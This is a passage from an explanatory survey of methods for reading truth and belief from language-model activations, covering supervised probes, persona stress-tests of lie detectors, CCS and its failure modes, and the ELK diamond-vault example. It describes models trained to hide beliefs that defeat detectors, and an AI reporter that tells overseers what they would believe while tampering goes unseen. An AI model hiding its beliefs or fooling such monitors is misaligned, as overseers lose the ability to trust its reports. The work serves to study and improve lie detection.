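In Llama2-7b, a supervised linear probe trained on science questions without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when no premise was present. The average rose to 0.78 when a premise supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.24 when the premise contradicted it. A credence should respond to evidence this way, but the probe also responded to text that had no bearing on the hypothesis. Replacing the premise with random characters changed the output by about 1.04 times the size of the premise effect, and using an unrelated premise changed it by 0.90 times. For a probe trained on prompts with premises, these figures improved to 0.52 and 0.58 but were still large.

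When a premise is false, a model can sensibly either accept what the text asserts or rely on its own assessment of the premise. If it accepts the text, calling the premise incorrect should reverse or remove the premise's effect. If it relies on its own assessment, this should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues found a mixture of both. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned more toward accepting the text's assertions than the base version did. Instruction tuning may therefore shift the representation that a probe reads from the model's own assessment toward what the text asserts.

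They also edited activations in Llama2-13b. When they moved affirmed premises toward falsehood along the direction a probe had found, the same probe gave lower probabilities to the hypotheses those premises supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and higher probabilities to the ones they contradicted. So the direction plays some part in how the model draws inferences, which counts toward the requirement of use. This doesn't show that the direction represents a stable opinion about the world, because a reader following an argument or a story would draw the same inferences even without believing the premises.

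### Role-play and the assistant's default belief

Giving a model different personas can test whether a probe follows the speaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition picks one speaker, the assistant, from the many a model can play. The researchers told three models to adopt 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 responses. Each question had a correct answer from the assistant and a wrong one from a persona.

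Most probes from earlier work could tell these answers apart when each followed the prompt that had produced it. In that setup, though, a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another feature:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt made the wrong answer more probable than the correct one.
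- For persona belief, the prompt described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- For compliance, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the correct answer broke it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

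| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements about cities and translations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
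| Chat replies, plus prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows use data from Marks and Tegmark. The statements in that data work much better as chat replies than as bare sentences. On the compliance test, the four earlier probes in the table nearly always scored an obedient wrong answer higher than a disobedient correct one.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three further tests are not very surprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from these features. Its score of 0.98 under the persona prompts is more informative, since none of its training examples involved role-play. The probe did worst on fictional personas, which suggests that sentences in a novel would be harder for it to classify than a medieval physician's errors.

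There are probably other features that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three further tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The experiments also used single questions, while models often drift into a persona over a long conversation. von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which representations of truth drifted very far during a conversation.

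The results support the idea that a probe can track something more stable than the current speaker's belief. They can't show whether this is the model's credence, truth or consensus, because the researchers discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the default assistant's belief matches the truth, and presumably most of the training text does too.

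A harder case is a model that hides a belief it learned in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 such models, after using their written reasoning to check that they held the hidden beliefs. On 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors worked better when the model was more capable. On the 13 specially trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the checks had favoured beliefs that show up in writing. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

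### Why predicting text could require a truth variable

If models have a truth variable, something in training must have rewarded it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can then better predict the second.

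They study this with sequences of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, a hidden bit $T$ equals 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all attributes.

Consider how well a model that has memorised $g$ can predict $y'$. If it ignores $T$, the best it can do is to give $g(x')$ a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. With many attributes, its average loss is approximately

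$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

If it knows $T$, its loss is zero when $T = 1$ and $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ when $T = 0$, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{T} = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|.$$

The terms with $|\mathcal{A}|$ cancel in the difference, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} - \mathcal{L}_{T} = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho),$$

the binary entropy of the truth rate. Knowing $T$ saves a whole bit per prediction if half of the sequences are true, about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are, and nothing if all of them are. The model can infer $T$ from the first pair, because a random attribute is rarely the correct one.

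Truth values in real text are much less closely tied to each other. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled 73,939 mentions of events by whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels were certain, of which 2.09 percent were false. Two mentions in the same article were both false 0.090 percent of the time, about twice the 0.044 percent expected if they were independent. The share of false mentions also varied 23 percent more between articles than expected by chance.

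This clustering is real but weak. If one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2 to about 4 percent. If all mentions in an article had the same truth value, knowing one would save about 0.15 bits in predicting the truth of another. At the measured rates, it saves roughly 0.0003 bits. The incentive here is far smaller than in the four-token model, although clues can add up over a long text and news articles probably vary less in reliability than the internet as a whole. The labels also measure false claims imperfectly. In this style of annotation, an event counts as false if the article presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse adds a false mention.

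### How layer normalisation makes truth linear

Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how a small network could compute the hidden bit. Their simplest model is a transformer with a single layer that gives equal weight to all tokens so far. Write $e$ for the vectors that represent tokens as inputs and $u$ for those that represent them as outputs. All of these vectors are perpendicular. Training leads to a matrix $W$ that acts on a subject and an attribute roughly as follows:

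$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where all four coefficients are positive. The subject adds the attribute that the model expects, and the attribute subtracts itself. If $y = g(x)$ and the coefficients match, everything cancels. If the text gives Rome as the capital of France, four terms are left over, so the activation vector is longer after a false pair than after a true one.

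For example, let all the coefficients be 1. At the token $y$, the rest of the activation has a squared length of 2. After a false pair, the leftover terms, averaged over two tokens, add 1 to that squared length. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then divides the vector by its length. A coordinate that was 1 in both cases becomes $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, after a true pair and $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, after a false one, so a linear probe can read truth from that coordinate.

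Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, because the activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The activations for France with Paris and Italy with Rome therefore have the same total as those for France with Rome and Italy with Paris. A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs then have the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

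Normalisation also helps with prediction. Dividing by a smaller length gives larger scores, so the model assigns a higher probability to $g(x')$ after a true pair. After a false pair, the correct attributes of both subjects tie for the highest score, so the prediction is less certain.

### Memorising first, then encoding truth

Ravfogel and colleagues observed two phases when they used a trainable version of the network with 512 subjects and a truth rate of 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. A linear probe for truth suddenly began to work only after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the time the network learned to be less confident after false pairs. This happened later with a truth rate of 0.999 and never happened with a rate of 1.

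The last result fits the formula, since $H_2(1) = 0$. But in the simplest model, whose attention pattern is fixed, truth became linearly readable even when all the training sequences were true. That encoding was a by-product of memorising facts, and training did not reward inferring $T$.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with more standard parts on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, pairing sentences with the same truth value. These models went through the same phases. The experiments show that co-occurrence can produce a linear truth variable. But the researchers built the co-occurrence into the data, so the experiments don't show that it is why ordinary language models have one.

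Tests on pretrained models give the hypothesis some support. Llama-3-8B assigned the correct ending of a sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95 percent accuracy in the model's middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. However, a model that simply imitated an unreliable speaker would also behave this way.

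In Pythia-6.9B, the phases overlapped. The researchers measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the sentences before it were true (0.5 is chance).

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth became gradually easier to read over many layers. They present their mechanism as one of several possibilities, and it doesn't seem to explain the separation in Pythia.

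### Truth as the most frequent answer

In the four-token model, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. False attributes are random, so each is rare. If most training sentences named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would memorise Sydney, and "Canberra" would count as the error. The hidden bit would then record whether a text agrees with the majority. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that probes find in pretrained models as consistency with most of the training examples.

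Under the co-occurrence hypothesis, a model could still learn to group "Canberra" with the truths even if "Sydney" were the more common answer, because texts that name Canberra as Australia's capital probably get other facts right more often than texts that name Sydney. None of these experiments tests this, because they create false statements by swapping in another attribute, which seldom produces a misconception that is common in text.

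## What negation and other logical constraints determine

Even if a model learns a truth variable from predicting text, someone without labels still has to find it among everything else in the activations. Logical constraints are one way to narrow the search, and CCS uses the simplest, negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they argue that truth has consistency properties that few other features are likely to share. This is a claim about identification, because it implies that consistency under negation rules out all but truth and a few other features.

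### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers. For "Are cats mammals?", the contrast pair consists of the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the activations at the last token of the two texts for question $i$. One text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe could succeed by detecting the last word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of each group:

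$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^- .$$

A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A degenerate probe that always outputs 0.5 also makes this term zero. The second term, confidence, penalises that solution because it is small only when at least one probability is near 0. After training, the probe's answer is "yes" if the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ exceeds 0.5.

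The loss does not determine which of the two labels means "true" and which means "false". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets that included movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers did.

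In a test closer to the situation that motivates the method, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's activations seem to have held correct information that its answers didn't reflect, but they report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may only have disrupted the model's output. CCS was less robust on activations from the decoder, the part of the model that produces the output, where the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

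CCS therefore often finds something that correlates with truth. Whether consistency under negation is what singles it out is another matter.

### Any feature of the questions reaches the optimum

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth at all. Let $s(q)$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, for example whether the question has more than ten words. Consider a probe with $p^+ = s(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - s(q)$. Its two loss terms are

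$$\big[s - (1-(1-s))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(s,\, 1-s)^2 = 0 .$$

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with more than ten words. The proof uses only the fact that $s$ has two values. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.

The paper's second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any two-valued feature of the questions, we can replace $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ wherever the probe's answer differs from the feature. The new probe matches the feature on every question and has the same loss. If the old probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

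For this to work, the confidence term needs a small change. The original term would go from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which keeps the term at 0.01. This doesn't weaken the method, since the motivation for CCS doesn't require the original asymmetry.

The theorems extend the earlier result that any split of the activations is a valid two-class model. Pairing the texts adds a constraint, but only on the two answers to a single question, so the probe's answer to one question gives no information about the right answer to the next.

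### What a linear probe can and can't express

Farquhar and colleagues note that such probes exist as functions, but that they may lie outside the class CCS searches and that training may not find them. CCS uses linear probes, so a defender could reply that this restriction excludes the arbitrary features.

The reply is partly right. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the answer of a linear CCS probe depends only on the difference within each pair,

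$$u_i = \tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^- ,$$

and is "yes" exactly when $w \cdot u_i > 0$. Anything that adds the same vector to both texts cancels. If a model represents the length of a question this way, length disappears from $u_i$ and the probe can't use it.

A feature survives the subtraction only if the activations combine it with the answer. Question length, for example, would survive only if some direction were positive for long questions with "Yes" and short questions with "No", and negative for the other two combinations. This pattern is called an exclusive or. Truth has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer in the text matches the correct answer. Linearity therefore rules out features that the model represents independently of the answer.

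But with too few questions the restriction has no force, because contrast pairs allow nearly as many accidental probes as single statements do. Suppose there are $N$ contrast pairs and the activations have $d$ coordinates. Subtracting the means creates two linear relations, since the "Yes" vectors now sum to zero and so do the "No" vectors. Assume that the vectors are otherwise in general position, meaning that they satisfy no further linear relations. This is possible only if

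$$2N - 2 \le d .$$

We can then find a weight vector $w$ that gives the texts any scores we like, as long as the scores also sum to zero within each group. If we give the "Yes" text of question $i$ a score $a_i$ and its "No" text $-a_i$, and set the offset $b$ to zero, the two probabilities add up to exactly 1. We make $a_i$ positive where we want the answer "yes" and negative where we want "no". If every $a_i$ is also far from zero, the loss is close to zero.

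The only constraint on the labeling is that the scores must sum to zero, $\sum_i a_i = 0$, so at least one must be positive and one negative. With three questions, scores of 5, 5 and $-10$ give the labeling "yes, yes, no", but no allowed scores give "yes" to all three. Linear probes can therefore produce all $2^N$ labelings except "all first answers true" and "all first answers false".

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the argument covers up to 2,049 pairs. Burns and colleagues had 600 training questions for most datasets, which would need only 1,198 dimensions with one prompt per question. But they usually trained on all of a dataset's prompts at once. With about nine prompts per dataset, that gives about 5,400 pairs, which is too many for the argument to apply.

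When a sample has many more pairs than the probe has dimensions, a linear probe can fit only a tiny fraction of the possible labelings. By a standard bound on the number of ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points, linear probes in 4,096 dimensions can produce at most about $2^{24{,}700}$ of the $2^{100{,}000}$ labelings of 100,000 pairs. A labeling chosen by coin tosses is almost certain not to be among them. Measuring the loss on pairs that weren't used in training can also expose probes that fit the training pairs only by chance.

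No amount of data can rule out a feature that the model systematically combines with the answer. Such features may include truth and a character's opinion. A defense of CCS requires them to be rare in language models, which neither the loss nor the linearity of the probe can establish.

### Why principal components do almost as well

CCS often worked with very few training pairs, sometimes with a single one. But with eight pairs, for example, at least 254 of the 256 possible labelings allow a loss near zero, provided the activations have enough dimensions. Since training still tended to find a direction that also worked on other questions, something besides the loss must have influenced which direction it found.

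A simpler method by Burns and colleagues suggests that the contrast pairs drive the performance of CCS. It collects the differences $u_i$, finds the direction along which they vary most (their top principal component), and answers each question by the sign of $u_i$ along that direction. This method has no consistency or confidence term, but its average accuracy was 70.1 percent, almost the same as for CCS. Scott Emmons drew attention to this in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues report that he put the simpler method at 97 to 98 percent of the effectiveness of CCS and concluded that the contrast pairs drive the performance.

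Fry and colleagues found the same with a different selection of models and datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Burns and colleagues | Fry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Not in the comparison | 63.9 |
| Top principal component | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 86.7 |

Even random directions did better than 50 percent, presumably in part because the evaluation picks the better of the two readings.

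The agreement between the methods has a mathematical explanation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, spell out. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both have mean zero after normalisation, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] .$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction along which the differences vary a lot therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents, so CCS favours the most salient contrast in the data.

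A probe's confidence is poor evidence that it has found truth. Fry and colleagues used a set of reading questions to compare probes on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, with probes on its decoder. The encoder probes gave much more extreme probabilities but were right only 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for the decoder probes.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

If CCS follows salience, adding a salient feature should mislead it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In each contrast pair, one text ended with the claim that the review was positive, and the other with the claim that it was negative. They then appended "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the other half.

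All the unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. Principal components and clustering mostly sorted the reviews by the appended word instead. CCS's results depended on the probe's random starting point, and a substantial number of the 50 runs sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed". A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations contained the information the other methods missed.

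Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel in the difference. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the word still affects the difference because the model also represents the exclusive or of the word and the answer. They cite evidence that models represent such combinations even for unrelated features. If so, the restriction to linear probes protects CCS less than it appears to, because the model already represents the combinations a probe would need.

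The second experiment used stated opinions, which are more likely than an appended "Banana" to occur in real data. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and mentioned after each review whether Alice thought it was positive. Her opinions were random. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, with much less variation between runs. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times.

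This doesn't show that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the feature could record only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. The model could compute that by comparing spellings, without representing Alice as a person.

A third experiment avoids such matches. The model had to choose the topic of a short text, after a prompt that began with examples of Alice's answers. In the modified version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. The prompt never gave her opinion on the final text, so a probe could follow it only if the model inferred it. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while they did well on other topics. Principal components and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

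This is the most interesting of the three experiments because it concerns an inferred opinion, but its result is the least well supported. The pattern didn't clearly appear in the two other models that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more models and couldn't reproduce the pattern, since CCS was highly accurate in both versions. The first two experiments are enough to refute the idea that negation consistency alone identifies truth, but they don't show how often CCS would find another feature instead of truth in ordinary data, where no prompt introduces one.

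Ordinary choices of wording can matter too. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. Without labels, a researcher cannot measure which prompt gives better accuracy.

### Subtracting the mean within each cluster

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They first average the two activations of each pair. The truth values of the two texts should cancel in this average, while anything the texts share, such as "Banana", remains. They then cluster the averages and normalise the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

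To see why this helps, suppose each difference has the form $u = rT + kB$, where $r$ is 1 if the first answer is correct and $-1$ if it isn't, and $k$ is 1 for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". Let $T$ and $B$ be perpendicular vectors with lengths 1 and 3. The variance is 9 along $B$ and 1 along $T$, so an unsupervised method will find $B$. But within the "Banana" cluster, $kB$ equals $B$ for every pair. If $r$ is 1 and $-1$ equally often there, the mean difference is $B$, and subtracting it leaves only $rT$.

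On the movie reviews with random words, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent and that of principal components from 51 to 81 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 percent. The researchers normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the probe had to classify each new review without information about its cluster.

The method can also remove information about truth. Subtracting a mean prevents a probe from giving the same answer to every question, and normalising within clusters prevents it from doing so within any cluster. If the algorithm grouped the positive reviews together, "positive" would be the right answer throughout that cluster, and the subtraction would erase that information. Averaging the pair doesn't prevent this, because both texts contain the review, which has its own sentiment. The clusters need to group texts by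 the distracting feature, and each cluster needs to include questions with different right answers, which nobody can check without labels.

A widespread misconception is harder to remove than a random word. In a cluster of health questions, for example, popular opinion favours "yes" on some and "no" on others, as truth does, so normalisation removes neither. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from knowledge that it simulates.

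### Testing a probe against negated statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) proposes checking probes for consistency instead of changing how they are trained. It pairs harmful claims with safe ones, often by adding or removing "not", and follows each claim with "Yes" or "No", which gives four texts per pair. A coherent probe should treat "Yes" after a statement the same as "No" after its negation.

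They measure this with two scores. One of them, the contradiction index, is

$$p(A, \text{yes})\,p(\bar A, \text{yes}) + p(A, \text{no})\,p(\bar A, \text{no}),$$

where $A$ is the safe claim and $\bar A$ the harmful one. If a probe gives 0.92 to "yes" and 0.08 to "no" for the safe claim, and 0.14 and 0.86 for the harmful claim, the index is about 0.20. If it gives 0.85 and 0.88 to "yes" for both claims, and the rest to "no", the index is about 0.77. A low index isn't enough by itself, since a probe with low outputs for nearly everything has one as well. The other score, polar consistency, compares the outputs that ought to match and turns negative when the probe's preferences conflict.

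Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control across 16 models. On the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32, while switching between negated and rephrased claims changed it by only 0.07. The scores therefore seem to depend on the meaning of "not", at least in the layers where the probe separated the claims well enough to be included in the analysis.

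The method is therefore useful as a diagnostic that can expose a probe that follows the word "not" or "Yes". Its stated purpose is to evaluate probes, not to improve them. But a probe that tracked which claims are socially acceptable could still get excellent scores, because negating an offensive claim usually makes it acceptable.

### Finding concepts by their relations

A natural next step is to require features to satisfy other logical relations besides negation. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group that included Laurito, describes CCS as one case of a general strategy, which is to write down how a concept relates to itself and to other concepts and then search the model for features that stand in those relations.

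The idea comes from Ramsification, a technique in the philosophy of science that uses a theory to define its own new terms. If a theory consists of a few sentences about electrons and charge, "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever makes those sentences as true as possible. Hänni warns that some contrived meanings will also make the sentences true. He therefore proposes searching only among the features that a model has learned, which he assumes are mostly natural concepts.

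For CCS, the theory has two sentences. A proposition and its negation have opposite values, and the values are extreme. Hänni proposes adding the rest of logic. For example, "A", "if A then B" and "not B" can't all be true, so a probe that gives all three a high value should pay a penalty. If the values are probabilities, they should also satisfy

$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B) .$$

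These extra relations let us tell "true" from "false". Negation alone doesn't, because swapping the two labels preserves every relation between a statement and its negation. But the swap breaks the equation above for any $A$ and $B$, because the left side becomes $1 - P(A)$ and the right side becomes $2 - P(A)$. The equation also implies that "A and B" is never more likely than "A", whereas under swapped labels "A and B" would never be less likely.

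Burns and colleagues describe a practical version. If CCS puts two statements in different classes, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is also false, and the class it falls into is the class of false statements. This works only if the model evaluates conjunctions correctly. The conjunctions must also be normalised with the means from the original questions, because they are all false and subtracting their own mean would erase the signal.

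Hänni had not yet run the new experiments when he proposed them, and he expected trouble from natural language, where "if A then B" can be hard to distinguish from "suppose A; then B". He also mentions a deeper problem with searching for a model's preferences by looking for a feature that obeys the axioms of rational choice between lotteries. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity, such as rainfall, satisfies those axioms, so the search could find a feature unrelated to what the model prefers.

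### Too many consistent valuations

Truth has the same problem. Suppose we assign arbitrary truth values to $n$ logically independent claims, such as "Paris is in France" and "whales are mammals". The ordinary truth tables then fix the value of every negation, conjunction and conditional we can build from them, and the result obeys all the laws of logic. There are $2^n$ such valuations, more than a million for 20 claims, and only one is correct.

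Conjunction determines which label means "true", but not which claims are true. We can reverse every simple claim and still get a consistent valuation if we then recompute the conjunctions. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Swapping the labels reverses all three values, making "A and B" true while A is false, which is a contradiction. If we reverse only A and B and recompute the conjunction, it stays false, and the valuation is consistent.

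Logically dependent claims allow fewer valuations than independent ones. Five buildings form ten pairs, so if no two are equally tall, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers about which building in each pair is taller. Most of these are inconsistent because they imply that some building is taller than itself. The remaining 120 correspond to the possible orders of the buildings by height. Logical consistency rules out almost 90 percent of the candidates but gives no reason to prefer the right order to its reverse.

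A probe can find only the consistent valuations that the model represents, and a model is unlikely to represent a world in which every claim is reversed. The strongest argument for logical constraints is that, combined with this limit on what models represent, they could leave very few candidates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few would remain. They expect the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people to be useful for predicting text, and such beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

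Logical constraints can exclude a feature that records the majority view, but they do not necessarily exclude one that records the share of people who accept a claim. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, another accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. One majority accepts A and another accepts B, but a majority rejects "A and B", so the majority view violates the rule for conjunctions. The shares who accept A, B and "A and B" are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are consistent probabilities. In general, if each person is consistent, the shares obey every law of probability because they are averages of consistent valuations.

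Stricter logical constraints could make the model's own beliefs harder to identify. A model's own credences may well be somewhat incoherent, as people's are. If the model can also simulate a character whose credences are more coherent, a probe for the character's credences would have a lower loss than a probe for the model's own.

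## Separating truth from what people would say

Representing what people believe helps a model predict the human text it is trained on, but those beliefs can satisfy every logical constraint and still be wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on AI systems in general, explains why human belief is hard to tell apart from truth even when some labels are available.

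### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering. They therefore consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

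People can only train the reporter on cases they understand, and two different reporters would answer all of those correctly. The direct translator computes the answer from the predictor's variables. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it to "in the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

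The argument rests on four premises:

- The predictor's internal state contains the right answer.
- The reporter can also work out what a person would believe.
- On every training question, what a person would believe is correct.
- Training selects a reporter only by how well its answers match the labels.

If all four hold, training could produce either reporter. Let $C$ be the set of questions that people can check, $t(q)$ the right answer to question $q$, and $m(q)$ the answer a person would believe. Then

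$$m(q) = t(q) \text{ for all } q \in C \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}_C(m) = \mathcal{L}_C(t)$$

for any loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ that depends only on the answers to questions in $C$. This is a failure of identifiability, because both reporters give the training labels the same distribution. The ambiguity isn't harmless either, since the two differ on exactly the questions that people can't answer themselves.

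The premise about human belief is easier to accept for a language model than for a video predictor, because people wrote most of the text the language model learned to predict. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, but it doesn't need to if the model has already computed the result. The premise that the model has the right answer is less certain. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they look for a feature of the computation that is robustly correlated with the fact and lowers the model's loss. A model may have no such feature for a scientific question nobody has settled.

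### What labels can rule out

Labels work very well against rivals that sometimes disagree with truth on checkable questions. Suppose an unsupervised method leaves 128 candidate features, one of which is truth, and each of the 127 wrong ones agrees with truth on at most 80 percent of questions. A wrong candidate then matches $n$ randomly chosen labels with a probability of at most $0.8^n$. The probability that any of them survives is at most

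$$127 \times 0.8^n,$$

which is about 4 percent for $n = 36$. Even with a million wrong candidates, 76 labels would keep this probability below 5 percent. Higher agreement is more expensive. If the 127 wrong candidates could agree with truth on 99 percent of questions, it would take 781 labels.

The calculation assumes that the labeled questions are a random sample of all the questions. Suppose people can check half of the questions, and a rival agrees with truth on all of those and on half of the rest. It agrees with truth on 75 percent of questions overall, so it meets the 80 percent condition. But every label comes from the half that people can check, so no number of labels can rule the rival out.

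Mistaken labels make the direct translator harder to learn. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990. Minimising the loss therefore favours the simulator, and a larger sample with the same error rate favours it more strongly.

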